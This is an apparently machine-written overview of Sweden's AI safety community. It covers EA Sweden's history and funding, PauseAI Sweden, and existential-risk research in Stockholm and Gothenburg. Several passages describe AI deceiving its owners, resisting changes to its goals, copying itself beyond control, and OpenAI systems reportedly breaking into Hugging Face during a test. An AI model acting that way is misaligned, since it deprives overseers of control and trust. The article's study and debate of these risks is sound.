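# Sweden's AI safety community: PauseAI Sweden, effective altruism and existential-risk research

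## Who makes up Sweden's AI safety community, and how did it form?

Sweden's AI safety community is a small network of researchers, effective altruists and activists, centred on Stockholm and Gothenburg. Its members believe that AI more capable than people might escape human control, and that human extinction could follow. Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, presented this view at a symposium in Lund in May 2025. In *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* ("AI is humanity's greatest fateful question"), Häggström (2025) acknowledged that other problems, including climate change, could also be described this way, but he had come to see the handling of AI as the largest and most urgent of them.

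RegleraAI.nu ("Regulate AI now"), a Swedish campaign website from the 2026 election year, states the reasoning bluntly. It argues that humans dominate the Earth because they are its most intelligent species, and that an AI smarter than humans would take that advantage away. If its goals differed from ours, we could do little to stop it. The website adds that nobody can yet guarantee what values such a system would have or be sure of switching it off, and it cites cyberattacks that AI systems have already carried out without instructions. Those incidents are decent evidence that developers can lose control of current systems. They don't establish that humanity could lose control irreversibly, but the website treats this as settled, calling it "impossible" (in translation) to control anything so intelligent. The wider community's argument requires only the weaker claim that control might fail.

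An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. AI safety is research and policy meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans in practically every field. The activists use "pause" to mean an internationally agreed halt to developing the most powerful AI systems until developers can make them safe. People would keep using existing systems during a pause.

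Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) described it as a growing strain within the movement. Effective altruists typically look for problems that are large, tractable and neglected, according to the movement's introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*. It gives the example of pandemics, where the United States spends around $8 billion a year on prevention, compared with roughly $280 billion a year on counterterrorism over the last decade. Human extinction caused by AI would be as large a problem as any, and longtermists would consider it even larger because they also count the generations that would never exist. Swedish effective altruists asked early on the harder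 question of whether anyone in Sweden can do much about it.

### The people who connect the strands

The researchers work mainly at Chalmers and at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. The effective altruists run the organisations, the office and many of the courses. The activists belong to PauseAI Sweden, which campaigns for a pause. One of them, Hådén (2026), argued in *Bred samlingsregering mot AI-hoten* ("A broad unity government against the AI threats") that AI is developing faster than society's ability to control it and that the parties must cooperate across the political blocs.

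These groups overlap, and Jonathan Salter belongs to most of them. He has directed Effective Altruism Stockholm since 2019 and founded and leads PauseAI Sweden, according to the speaker biography in *A history of how the AI safety movement shot itself* (2025), Chalmers' notice for a talk he gave in Häggström's AI ethics seminar. He also co-founded AI Safety Collab, a non-profit that trains and recruits people for the field. According to the biography, he had spent 12 years in the AI safety movement, so he was involved from about 2013, before Swedish effective altruists had any organisation to join.

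Alvin Ånestrand plays a similar role in western Sweden. He co-founded AI Safety Gothenburg, writes the blog Forecasting AI Futures, and has spoken in the same seminar. There, in Chalmers' *AI turning points timelines and stakes*, he discussed events that might redirect AI development, such as job losses that shift public opinion or AI systems that copy themselves beyond anyone's control.

### How Effektiv Altruism Sverige began

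People who wanted to grow effective altruism in Sweden started meeting in 2015, mostly in Stockholm. According to Anderljung's plan for 2018, they built momentum before founding a national body, chiefly through student groups at Stockholm University, the Stockholm School of Economics and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. In September 2016 they created Effektiv Altruism Sverige (EA Sweden), which a committee of five ran through 2017. In its first year, EA Sweden drew about 180 people to a talk by William MacAskill, the Scottish philosopher who helped found the movement. Its members also lectured elsewhere, including at Almedalen, Sweden's annual political gathering.

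Markus Anderljung then became its full-time employee. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund's *December 2017* (2017) lists an $83,264 grant to him, paid in January 2018 (the entry spells his name "Anderberg").

Anderljung's plan is the best evidence of why the Swedish groups leaned towards existential risk so early. He thought Sweden probably contributed little to global catastrophic risk, and saw its strength in its people, naming Häggström and three Swedish-born thinkers, Nick Bostrom, Max Tegmark and Anders Sandberg. He also counted the Institute for Futures Studies and the Global Challenges Foundation as institutions the movement could draw on. By his reckoning, Sweden ranked seventh in the world for the share of its people who had signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate part of their income.

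His main proposal was that Swedish institutions should find a way to represent future generations, who cannot vote, because this might lead to policies that lower existential risk. He took the model from Britain, where campaigners had just helped set up a parliamentary group for future generations. He had concluded from a forthcoming British paper that bodies with soft influence last longer than bodies with a veto. He also considered ranking the Swedish parties by how effective their foreign aid policies were, but dropped the idea, which came from the global-poverty side of the movement.

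He also gave three reasons for trying politics in a small country. Politicians there are closer to voters, so campaigners learn sooner whether their campaign is working. Countries are more willing to copy a policy once another country has adopted it. And if the attempt made effective altruism look strange, the damage might be limited to the Swedish-speaking world.

### Members, staff and money

EA Sweden is a membership organisation whose members elect the board and vote on motions at the annual meeting, according to its invitation to the meeting. In its review of 2023, EA Sweden reported that its formal membership grew from 520 to 642 that year. It also reported a team of four, equivalent to 3.25 full-time posts, and a budget of $355,000 for 2024. Wasteson Wallén is its executive director. In September 2026, EA Sweden was recruiting a full-time career adviser, according to a listing on *The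 Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*.

A good part of the money has come from the movement's international funds. Longterm Wiki (2026), which republishes the funds' grant data, lists $66,000 in April 2023 for a year's rent on the Stockholm office. Longterm Wiki's *Funding for a three-day EAGx-inspired annual conference* lists two smaller sums, $8,700 in July 2024 for that conference and $4,600 in October 2021 for a Nordic meeting of senior existential-risk researchers and newcomers. This reliance leaves the organisation vulnerable to funding decisions made abroad. It faced a €65,000 shortfall for 2024, which it put at 18% of its budget and blamed partly on its own growing ambitions and partly on a drop in central funding.

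What does the money buy? In 2023 mostly events, advice and desk space:

| Activity in 2023 | Scale |
|---|---|
| EAGxNordics, a regional conference | over 500 attendees |
| Introductory lectures | 17, with more than 500 people |
| Swedish community conference | over 100 participants |
| Summer retreat | 28 participants |
| One-to-one careers sessions | 96, with 52 people |
| Shared office | about 15 people, at least two days a week |

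EA Sweden also acts as the legal employer for people whose projects have no organisation of their own, and holds funds for others. Of the 52 people it advised, at least three moved to jobs that its own staff judged significantly more useful. Wasteson Wallén has himself complained, in a comment on the movement's forum, that such organisations lack indicators of real impact and rely instead on outputs like completion rates.

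Everyday events are far smaller than the conferences. According to the event pages, 16 people attended EA Sweden's *Fireside chat with Chantal Shaib, PhD*, an online talk about a career in AI safety, and 15 attended its *EA Social*, an evening of games in March. Two attended its *EAS Lunch 2nd edition*, on the AI race between the United States and China.

Anderljung admitted that in the early days EA Sweden was more or less the same as EA Stockholm. It has since spread, though students still do much of the local work. EA SASSE's *Effective Altruism* describes the group at the Stockholm School of Economics as a branch of EA Sweden that offers lunch lectures and careers workshops. At Stockholm University, EA SU and EA Sweden have held an introductory lecture. EA KTH holds regular meetups for engineering students, and EA Gothenburg has its web page on the Chalmers student union's site.

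### Poverty, animals and AI

None of these groups is only about AI. EA KTH lists climate change, animal suffering and global poverty ahead of advanced AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and EA Gothenburg covers a similar range. But AI safety was the most popular cause in EA Sweden's community survey for its 2023 review, with 51% of respondents interested in it, compared with 40% for global health and wellbeing and 36% for climate change. Only 73 people answered, and EA Sweden warned that they may be its most committed members, so the results are a better guide to that core than to all 642.

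Ge Effektivt ("Give Effectively"), a separate non-profit at the same street address as EA Sweden, passes donations on to charities working mainly on global health, climate and animal welfare. AI is not on its list. A rough division seems to have developed, in which Swedish effective altruists donate to help poor people and animals but direct their careers towards AI. The survey is consistent with this interpretation but doesn't prove it. In the survey, 24% of respondents gave away a tenth or more of their income, and 73% strongly believed that effective altruism would guide their future career choices.

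Four of the seven new groups EA Sweden counted for 2023 were for AI safety, which shows the tilt more clearly. The idea for AI Safety Nordics, a joint initiative, took shape at a retreat that EA Sweden held that year for Nordic and Baltic organisers. By the time of the review, the initiative had put more than 100 people through introductory AI safety courses.

### The AI safety groups

AI Safety Gothenburg holds fortnightly workshops and has 213 members on the events site Meetup. Some sessions go through a research agenda or give a crash course in a technical concept, some help people plan a career in the field, and others are open discussions. The organisers want to know how to design systems far more powerful than today's, how to keep them from being stolen, and how to avoid what they call "a suicidal race between companies and countries".

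In spring 2024 AI Safety Gothenburg ran two courses, which it advertised in *AI Safety courses*. One covered governance (policy, regulation and international agreements), and the other covered alignment, the technical work of getting AI systems to act in line with human values. Participants read assigned texts, met weekly to discuss them, and received a certificate at the end. They could also take on a research project. More than 20 groups around the world hosted the same programme, so the Gothenburg volunteers did not have to write a curriculum.

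Stockholm AI Safety works more like a reading circle. It meets in EA Sweden's office at Sveavägen 76. For one meeting, the organisers asked everyone to read or listen to much of a long article by the research group Forethought about preparing for an "intelligence explosion", a sudden leap in AI ability. Such a leap is usually expected to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI in turn. The reading for a meeting in May 2026 included work by METR, an American organisation that measures what AI models can do, and some spooky or funny AI incidents. Further south, people have started informal discussion evenings in Lund and Malmö. The host in Lund welcomed people who think we are doomed, people who think we will be okay and people who are just curious.

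Häggström's 2026 talk in Stockholm brought the strands together. A Chalmers professor and member of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, he spoke to an AI safety audience at the effective altruists' office, while others followed a live stream. He reviewed the state of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, and its implications for risk. He then discussed what humanity could do to make things go well, which is also the activists' question. It is hard to see where such a talk would take place without the office, so the 2023 rent grant matters more than its size suggests.

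### Criticism and the FTX collapse

The worst blow to effective altruism's reputation was the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was closely associated with the movement and had funded, or promised to fund, two charities in its spirit. Le Grand and Roberts (2022), in *Ineffective altruism or more effective*, noted that the quality press criticised effective altruism rather than crypto-currencies. Anderljung had hoped that the damage from any Swedish mistake would stay in Sweden, but in this case the damage reached Sweden from abroad.

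EA Sweden's director and executive manager were both new to their jobs when the crash happened. In its 2023 review, the organisation mentioned the crash as part of the background to its priorities for the year, which included more members, a regional conference and a strategy for recruiting women and non-binary people. One participant in the Nordic conference wrote afterwards that "negative events in the global community" that autumn and winter had nearly made them return to the corporate world, and that the conference had restored their motivation. EA Sweden also reported features in three newspapers and magazines during 2023, with a combined reach of 600,000 to 700,000 people.

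EA Sweden reported that men made up 62% of the community and that 89% of men felt strongly welcome at events, compared with 62% of women and non-binary people. It called AI safety heavily male-dominated and conceded that its outreach had no carefully worked-out strategy.

The American writer Phil Torres used a cautionary example of Häggström's in an attack on longtermism. A commenter in the forum thread *Phil Torres article the dangerous ideas of longtermism* called this misleading because, as the commenter understood it, Häggström broadly agrees with longtermism and had offered the example to show how not to practise it. If this second-hand account is right, Häggström accepts the general view but sees a danger in how people might apply it.

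By 2026 the international dispute over effective altruism had moved from crypto money to AI. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that the Trump administration attacked the movement for spreading AI "doom", while critics of the attack called it a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI risk.

Salter's complaint is nearly the opposite. In a seminar talk in October 2025, he argued that the AI safety movement had been deeply involved in making modern AI, and that many of its actions had sped up what it feared. This is difficult to test, since nobody can rerun the past fifteen years without the movement. If he is right, the Swedish groups' efforts to train more people for AI safety careers could do harm as well as good, depending on where those people end up working. That conclusion is awkward for Salter, who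 also runs the Stockholm effective altruists and co-founded a training organisation.

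## What does existential-risk research in Stockholm and Gothenburg study?

In the autumn of 2017, Chalmers and the University of Gothenburg ran a two-month guest programme on existential risk. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford, was its scientific leader, and Häggström organised it locally. Chalmers expected more than thirty visiting researchers, each staying at least a week, according to its press release, *Researchers take a holistic approach to threats to humanity*. Häggström thought that hardly anyone studied the threats together, and he wanted to consider nuclear war, climate change, synthetic viruses, failing harvests and AI that escapes human control side by side. The plans included a public workshop for about 80 people and a day-long exercise on a sudden fall in world food production.

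While the programme was still running, Sandberg (2017) blogged about some of the ideas that had come out of it. Part of the case for preventing extinction assumes that a bigger future is always better, and some participants challenged that. But even someone who wants only a modest future for humanity needs humanity to survive, so the conclusion that extinction should be prevented may not depend on the assumption. The group also discussed how to divide effort between preventing extinction and preventing futures with astronomical amounts of suffering. Another theme was that the same behaviour can fit many different sets of goals, which makes it hard to infer people's values or an AI's goals.

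Häggström (2019), in *Our special issue on existential risk to humanity is now published*, recalled that the daily seminars could go on for hours. Ten papers from the seminars appeared in the journal Foresight in March 2019. Häggström and Rhodes (2019) introduced them in *Guest editorial*. Phil Torres, who later attacked longtermism, opened the collection with a survey that sorted the main risks into environmental damage, increasingly available weapons, and AI. Karin Kuhlemann argued that dramatic scenarios distract people from slow, "unsexy" dangers, with overpopulation at their core. Two papers were about surviving a catastrophe, one on islands as refuges and the other on feeding people when sunlight fails. Sandberg wrote about what happens when computers make decisions faster than people can follow.

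From 2017 to 2019, Häggström continued some of this work in an internally funded project at Chalmers University of Technology. According to the university's *Studier i existentiell risk* ("Studies in existential risk"), one part dealt with cases where reducing the risk of extinction might raise the risk of astronomical suffering. Another dealt with the unresolved question in probability theory of how people should reason from facts about their own position, such as being alive at this point in history. The "Doomsday argument", which tries to estimate how long humanity will last from our place in the order of human births, depends on the answer. The project also aimed to propose ways to keep a powerful AI "in a box", cut off from the world, or, "perhaps more realistically", to show that such methods would work only briefly.

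### The Institute for Futures Studies and the Mimir Center

Unlike the Gothenburg programme, the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm is a permanent institution. The Swedish government founded it in 1973 as part of the Prime Minister's Office, and it became an independent research foundation in 1987. The government still appoints the board, which appoints the director, according to the institute's *About us* page. Most of the institute's money comes from competitive research grants, and it also receives a grant from the state budget. Its *Funding* page lists the Swedish Research Council and the Global Challenges Foundation among its funders for 2025.

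Gustaf Arrhenius, a professor of practical philosophy at Stockholm University, became the institute's director in 2014. Directors usually leave after about six years, but in 2018 the board extended his term to 2026, as the institute announced in *Gustaf Arrhenius receives prolonged appointment as director of the institute* (2018). Each director writes the research programme, so a successor could devote more or less of it to existential risk.

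The institute set up the Mimir Center in 2023 for basic research on the long-term future of civilisation. According to the institute's page *The Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research*, the center's duration was 2023 to 2025 and its funding came through Effective Giving, a philanthropic organisation. It was led first by Karim Jebari and then by Joe Roussos. Both are philosophers, as are most of the other members, including Arrhenius. Only some of their research is about existential risk. Their topics include social collapse and decisions under great uncertainty, but also the management of space, relations between humans and animals, and whether a computer copy of a person's mind would be the same person.

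Sandberg was also a member. He has a doctorate in computer science from Stockholm University, moved to Oxford in 2006, and spent most of his time there at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Häggström (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, counted Mimir among the places it had helped inspire. He guessed that the conflict with the faculty might have arisen because people who believe they are lowering the odds of human extinction may find academic rituals superfluous and neglect them. Sandberg is now a researcher at the Institute for Futures Studies. According to the institute's *The technology futures and limits project*, he led a one-year project there in 2025 on the fundamental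 limits of technology, funded by the Sätila Foundation.

Little of the institute's work concerns existential risk. Its list of *Research projects* has about 80 entries in order of size, and Mimir comes eighth. Judging by the short descriptions, two others, Sandberg's project and Cogito Machina, come close to the subject. Cogito Machina is about what artificial general intelligence (AGI) would require and how anyone might recognise it. About ten more projects study AI in present-day settings, such as recruitment, breast cancer screening and public administration. Most of the rest deal with climate policy, migration, crime, democracy and moral philosophy.

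The institute's response to an AI incident in 2026 fits this pattern. That summer, OpenAI's systems broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. In October, the institute's *News* ran the headline "Hold Companies Accountable". An existential-risk researcher would more likely have asked what the break-in implied about controlling stronger systems.

### Will the danger ever pass?

Mimir's most direct contribution to the extinction debate is a working paper by Jebari and Julia Adler. It examines a problem with the common longtermist claim that preventing extinction has astronomical value because so many people could live in the future. Those people will exist only if humanity also survives every later danger. The philosopher David Thorstad has pointed out that pessimism about extinction risk is awkward for longtermists, because if the risk stays high, averting one catastrophe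 mostly delays extinction until the next.

The "time of perils" hypothesis would solve this problem. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) defines it as the claim that extinction risk is much higher now than in the past, will stay high for a few centuries, and will then fall permanently to a very low level. People rarely dispute that risk has risen, but the predicted fall is controversial, and Thorstad complained that hardly anyone had argued for it beyond vague appeals to things like growing wisdom. Jebari and Adler show why the fall matters with an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at one in six. If that risk never fell, the chance of catastrophe within a thousand years would be 84%.

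If humanity faces the same extinction risk *r* in every century, it reaches the second century with probability 1 − *r*, the third with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding these up, starting with 1 for this century, gives an expected future of 1/*r* centuries, including the one in which humanity dies out. At a constant 10%, that is 10 centuries. If the risk is 10% this century and 0.1% in every later one, the expected future is 1 + 0.9 × 1,000, or 901 centuries.

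Now suppose that somebody could remove this century's 10% risk entirely. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from the working paper.

| Extinction risk after this century | Expected future, in centuries | Centuries gained by removing this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for ever | 10 | 1 |
| 1% for ever | 91 | 10 |
| 0.1% for ever | 901 | 100 |
| 10% for nine more centuries, then 0.1% for ever | about 355 | about 39 |
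| 0.1% for five centuries, then 10% for ever | about 14 | about 1.5 |

The same rescue is worth a hundred times more if the later risk is 0.1% than if it stays at 10%. In the last two rows, a long delay before the risk falls reduces the value of acting now but much of it remains, whereas nearly all of it is lost if the safe period doesn't last. Anyone defending the time of perils hypothesis therefore has to show, above all, that the low risk would be permanent.

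Jebari and Adler suggest that a "world system of governance" could reduce the risk. By this they mean global institutions that settle disputes, make war between states much less likely and help countries cooperate. The system could be a world state or a dense union of sovereign states. They expect it to prevent wars between great powers, end the arms races that lead states to neglect safety precautions, and solve problems where each country would rather rely on others' efforts. This would reduce the pressure to race to develop AI and improve the chances of regulating it globally.

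They draw on three schools of international relations to explain why one might expect such a system. Realists think that states put security first because no authority stands above them. Since nuclear weapons now allow even a small state to destroy a large one, some realists concluded that states would have to accept common control of these weapons. Constructivists emphasise ideas and status. In the best-known constructivist argument, Alexander Wendt claims that people and states will keep struggling for recognition as equals until a world state guarantees it, which he guessed would take about 200 years. Liberals expect trade, international institutions and democracy to reinforce one another until war becomes practically impossible, roughly as in the European Union.

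The argument is inventive, but the agreement between the schools is weaker than it looks. They disagree about what drives states, so at most one can be right about the main cause, and each has members who reject the conclusion. John Mearsheimer, a prominent realist, holds that institutions merely reflect the interests of powerful states and that oceans prevent any one state from dominating the world. Jebari and Adler answer the point about oceans by citing long-range drones, space systems and cyberwarfare, but they leave the more damaging point about institutions for others to answer.

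Jebari and Adler respond better to Thorstad's own objection. He calculated that a world government would have perhaps 20 times as much reason as the United States to protect humanity, because it would answer for everyone rather than 4% of the world's people, but he didn't think this was enough. They reply that the benefit of world unity comes from removing the rivalry between states, so it doesn't depend on how much any government cares.

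The table shows that most of the value lies in permanence, but on this point the paper mainly reports that Wendt, the liberals and some realists believe their preferred system would be stable. That is thin support for a claim about thousands of years. The paper's conclusion is more careful, saying only that the following centuries, and perhaps millennia, are likely to be survivable. The paper also considers only extinction. A stable world tyranny might keep everyone alive and still be an existential catastrophe, so a system that lowers one kind of existential risk could raise another.

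Timing is a further problem for AI in particular. In 2024 Häggström said that the decisive breakthrough might come in two, five or ten years, or perhaps in twenty or more. If he is even roughly right, a world order that takes two centuries to form will come too late for this danger and could help only with later ones.

### Häggström's argument about AI goals

Häggström became known for his work in probability theory and statistical mechanics before he turned to global risks. He published a book on them, *Here Be Dragons*, in 2016. He is also an affiliated researcher at the Institute for Futures Studies. His case for taking AI risk seriously builds on a theory by Bostrom and the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The theory distinguishes final goals, which a system pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else.

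The theory has two main parts. The first, which Bostrom (2012) called the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, nobody can count on a very intelligent machine to be kind. The second, instrumental convergence, holds that systems with very different final goals will tend to adopt the same instrumental goals. In the interview *Haggstrom on AI motivations and risk* (2019), Häggström discussed three of these: acquiring resources, protecting one's goals from change, and deception.

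A system whose only final goal is to prove as many theorems as possible has a reason to acquire more computers, because they would help it. It also has a reason to prevent its owners from giving it a different goal, because it would then prove fewer theorems. If the owners would intervene on learning this, it has a reason to hide it from them. Such a system could harm people without any built-in hostility if it is capable enough to succeed and its final goal leaves out something they need.

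Häggström also examined four possible weaknesses in the theory in his paper for the Foresight issue, *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019). First, some final goals refer to themselves and may be contradictory, such as a goal of having no goals, so not every combination of goal and intelligence is possible. Second, it is difficult to define a goal in terms of physics so that it keeps its meaning as the machine learns more about the world, a problem Tegmark had already raised. Third, if moral truths exist, a superintelligence might discover them and act on them. Fourth, human motives are messy, with no clear line between what we want for its own sake and what we want as a means to something else, so a machine's might be messy too.

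The self-reference problem rules out only some odd goals. The other problems are broader and make it doubtful that anyone can predict what a superintelligence would do. That doubt isn't reassuring, because a machine with messy or shifting goals could be as hard to control as one with a single fixed goal, and would be harder to plan for.

This is why Häggström's recent arguments rely less on the theory and more on the ethics of gambling. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing the passenger, two family members and the driver. Any sane passenger would refuse. The example is a good argument against the idea that a small probability of disaster is automatically acceptable, but it is weaker as a comparison of risks and benefits, because advanced AI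 might cure diseases, which is worth more than saving five minutes. Someone who expects large benefits and a tiny risk could agree that the passenger should refuse and still want to develop advanced AI.

Häggström replies that opponents of halting the AI race must be very confident that humanity would survive without a halt. In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, he concedes that they may turn out to be right but says he won't bet the future of humanity on it.

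Jebari raised a different doubt in the same Foresight issue, where he and Joakim Lundborg argued that a very rapid machine takeover is unlikely. They based their argument on a distinction between intelligence and *techne*, the Greek word for skill or craft, which they treat as the broader notion. Häggström and Rhodes acknowledged in their editorial that, if this argument is right, the scenarios in Häggström's paper might be less likely than people had suggested. A slower takeover would still be dangerous, but people would have more time to notice and respond.

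### Hattiangadi on imitation and intelligence

Anandi Hattiangadi, a professor of philosophy at Stockholm University and a researcher at the institute, argues that much research on artificial general intelligence (AGI) wrongly assumes that a machine is as intelligent as a human if it produces intelligent behaviour. In her view, a machine could mimic the behaviour without the capacities that make up human intelligence, above all the capacity for moral action. She expects developers to build this kind of "ersatz-AGI" in the near future, and she sketches how they might build a true and moral AGI instead. She presented the argument at a seminar in Stockholm, *Artificial General Intelligence*, in September 2025.

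If she is right, a machine that passes every test of general intelligence might still not think as humans do, and forecasts of when "true" AGI will arrive may be based on the wrong measure. Her argument would also undercut the hope that a clever enough machine will work out what is right and do it, since it implies that an ersatz-AGI couldn't act morally, however well it talked about ethics.

Such machines could still be dangerous. Häggström uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to achieve goals, and a system can acquire resources or deceive people whether or not it understands anything in Hattiangadi's sense. The break-in at Hugging Face happened whether or not OpenAI's models understood anything. Hattiangadi doesn't claim that such machines are safe. According to the summary of her public talk in Copenhagen, *Artificial General Intelligence*, a machine that merely convinces people it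 has a human kind of mind is more worrying than one that really has it.

Her view would count against the extinction scenario only if imitation also breaks down when a system has to carry out long plans in unfamiliar conditions. In that case, an ersatz-AGI might do plenty of damage through errors and people's misplaced trust in it, but it would struggle to outmanoeuvre humanity. Whether imitation does break down this way is mostly an empirical question, which a definition of intelligence can't settle.

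## How have Bostrom, Tegmark and Sandberg been received in Sweden?

Nick Bostrom, Max Tegmark and Anders Sandberg all studied in Sweden before they became well known abroad. Bostrom earned his first degree at the University of Gothenburg, in philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI, and then studied philosophy and physics at Stockholm University, according to the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*. He moved to London in 1996 and later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

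### Bostrom's reviewers

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom set out the theory of final and instrumental goals that Häggström builds on. Bostrom also wrote that recursive self-improvement could be fast enough to leave people little time to correct a mistake.

Häggström reviewed the book for the Swedish magazine Axess that year. In his English version, *Superintelligence review* (2014), he called it "terribly important" and hoped people would discuss it as widely as possible. He had much more to say and promised a series of further blog posts.

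The computer scientist Thore Husfeldt enjoyed the book but doubted its central worry. In *Monstret i Turings bibliotek* (2015) ("The monster in Turing's library"), an essay in the philosophy journal Filosofisk tidskrift, he agreed that a perfectly obedient machine could be deadly. His example is the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a magic broom to fill a bath and can't make it stop. A superintelligent broom might kill the apprentice and throw him in, since a human body is 70% water. Husfeldt also accepted that some possible program must be far cleverer than any person, because it would be odd if evolution had already hit on the best possible problem-solver, but he argued that nobody would find that program.

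Husfeldt imagines a library that holds every possible computer program. It includes a superintelligence, but checking the programs one by one to find it is hopeless. One program that prints "Hello, world!" is 23 characters long. With an alphabet of 128 characters, there are 128²³ possible programs of that length, or about 3 × 10⁴⁸. A computer that had checked a billion programs a second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10²⁶, too few to cover even the programs of 13 characters. Bostrom had written that once researchers could automatically simulate small amounts of brain tissue, the rest would be a matter of scaling, but Husfeldt saw scaling as the whole problem.

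Husfeldt knew there were better ways to search the library than blindly. Evolution reached the human brain through a trail of gradual improvements. But he thought nobody knew how to recognise or follow such a trail, and he considered machine learning an unlikely one because it didn't try to model thinking. This part of the essay has aged badly. Machine learning typically adjusts a program in small steps to get better results, and by 2026 it had produced systems that write and test whole software projects. The size of the library is no longer much of a reason to think this trail can't lead to superintelligence, though the progress so far doesn't prove that it will. Husfeldt admitted he was betting civilisation on the difficulty of a problem he couldn't define, and he thought research on formalising human values and verifying software was worthwhile in any case.

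Fri Tanke published Jim Jakobsson's Swedish translation, *Superintelligens*, in 2017 and advertised it with Tegmark's praise of Bostrom as one of the world's sharpest thinkers. The philosopher Lars Bergström (2019), who reviewed it in the same journal, was less impressed. He didn't know whether to believe Bostrom's prediction that machines will outclass humans or his statement in the preface that the book is probably seriously mistaken.

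Bergström's main objection was that a machine does only what its programmer has directly or indirectly ordered. A pocket calculator isn't curious, he argued, and a chess program has no goals beyond the problems people give it. He asked why a general intelligence would want to make paperclips or start rewriting itself, and confessed that he had not understood Bostrom's answer. If such a machine did something stupid, he thought the programmer would be to blame. He concluded that AI researchers were the ones who needed controlling, though he thought this was probably impossible.

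One answer to the question about self-improvement is that companies can tell their systems to work on better AI, so the machines don't need to be curious. The point about obedience also fits today's systems poorly. Developers train them instead of writing out every instruction, and the results can surprise everyone, as when OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face during a test. But Bergström's conclusion that the danger lies with the builders is close to what Swedish activists believe, since a pause is a way of controlling AI researchers.

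Bostrom sometimes describes a superintelligence as an agent with a utility function, a rule that scores every possible world. Bergström also objected, on more technical grounds, that this description erases the distinction between final and instrumental goals, because the function and the agent's beliefs together specify all its motives at once. But the distinction remains even for an agent that scores worlds by their number of paperclips. It wants factories only because they make high-scoring worlds more likely, and it would stop wanting them if they stopped producing paperclips.

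Bergström's last point is harder to dismiss. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence might reason better about ethics than we do. Bergström replied that it might then conclude that humanity does more harm than good and ought to disappear. Anyone who trusted its moral judgement would have to accept that conclusion, and would no longer have a control problem to solve.

Bostrom also expected enormous benefits if the transition went well, including longer and healthier lives, and he returned to that subject in *Deep Utopia* (2024). By then his reputation had suffered. In January 2023 he apologised for a racist email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996. The *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* includes a 2023 controversy over Bostrom among the troubles that led to the closure of his Oxford institute the following year. The faculty had imposed a hiring freeze before the controversy, so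 the troubles had already begun.

### Tegmark's fame and the call for a pause

Tegmark studied at the Stockholm School of Economics and KTH before moving to the United States, where he is a physics professor at MIT. His book *Life 3.0* (2017) is named after life that can redesign both its body and its mind, which advanced AI might become. He wants people to decide what kind of future they want before that happens.

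The consultancy BCG interviewed Tegmark around the time the Swedish edition came out. BCG's *Sverige kan bli föregångsland inom tillämpning av AI* ("Sweden can become a pioneer in applying AI") described his status as close to a rock star's, with packed halls and selfies after the lectures. It also mentioned that he had been named "the world's smartest Swede" (in translation), which he dismissed as the sort of thing journalists do. BCG took its headline from his optimism about Swedish business. Because BCG advises companies on using AI, it had an obvious reason to prefer that to a line about extinction, and its readers could admire Tegmark without sharing his main worry.

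Tegmark has also received official honours in Sweden. According to the anti-racist magazine Expo, he was Global Swede of the Year in 2020 and became an international fellow of the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences (IVA) in 2021. Expo added that organisers often invite him to debate AI and nuclear weapons. The Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit he co-founded in 2014 and leads, also lists a gold medal from IVA.

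The institute organized two of the best-known public appeals about AI. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In October 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. The second demand is much closer to what Swedish activists mean by a pause, because the prohibition would end when those conditions were met rather than after a set period.

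Häggström signed the 2023 letter and was still calling for a pause three years later. Heath (2026), in *Då är loppet redan kört* ("Then the race is already over"), recalled that Häggström proposed one to the parties on Swedish Radio in August 2026, two weeks before the last of the station's election programmes on AI. Häggström sees a double-digit percentage risk of things going really badly for humanity. In the last programme, Erik Slottner, the minister responsible for digitalisation, said he didn't share such fears and that a single Swedish minister could hardly sway China. Heath, who had also put a question to the parties, noticed that the politicians became quieter when the discussion turned to problems specific to AI and livelier when it returned to familiar political topics.

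### The Nya Dagbladet grant letter

In January 2023 Expo reported that the Future of Life Institute had promised $100,000 to a foundation run by the editors of Nya Dagbladet, a Swedish news site that Expo describes as pro-Nazi. Expo quoted the editor-in-chief casting doubt on the Holocaust, and another editor urging readers to vote for the Nordic Resistance Movement, a violent Nazi group. The foundation's stated purpose was to promote independent journalism. When county officials doubted that it had enough money to operate, its chairman told them about the American grant and sent them a letter that bore Tegmark's signature. That made the letter a public document.

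Expo emailed Tegmark questions in mid-December 2022. He answered that the institute had approved no grants to anyone in Scandinavia. Expo then showed him the letter, and he stopped replying. Another board member, and later a law firm, said that the institute had paid nothing and had no plans to.

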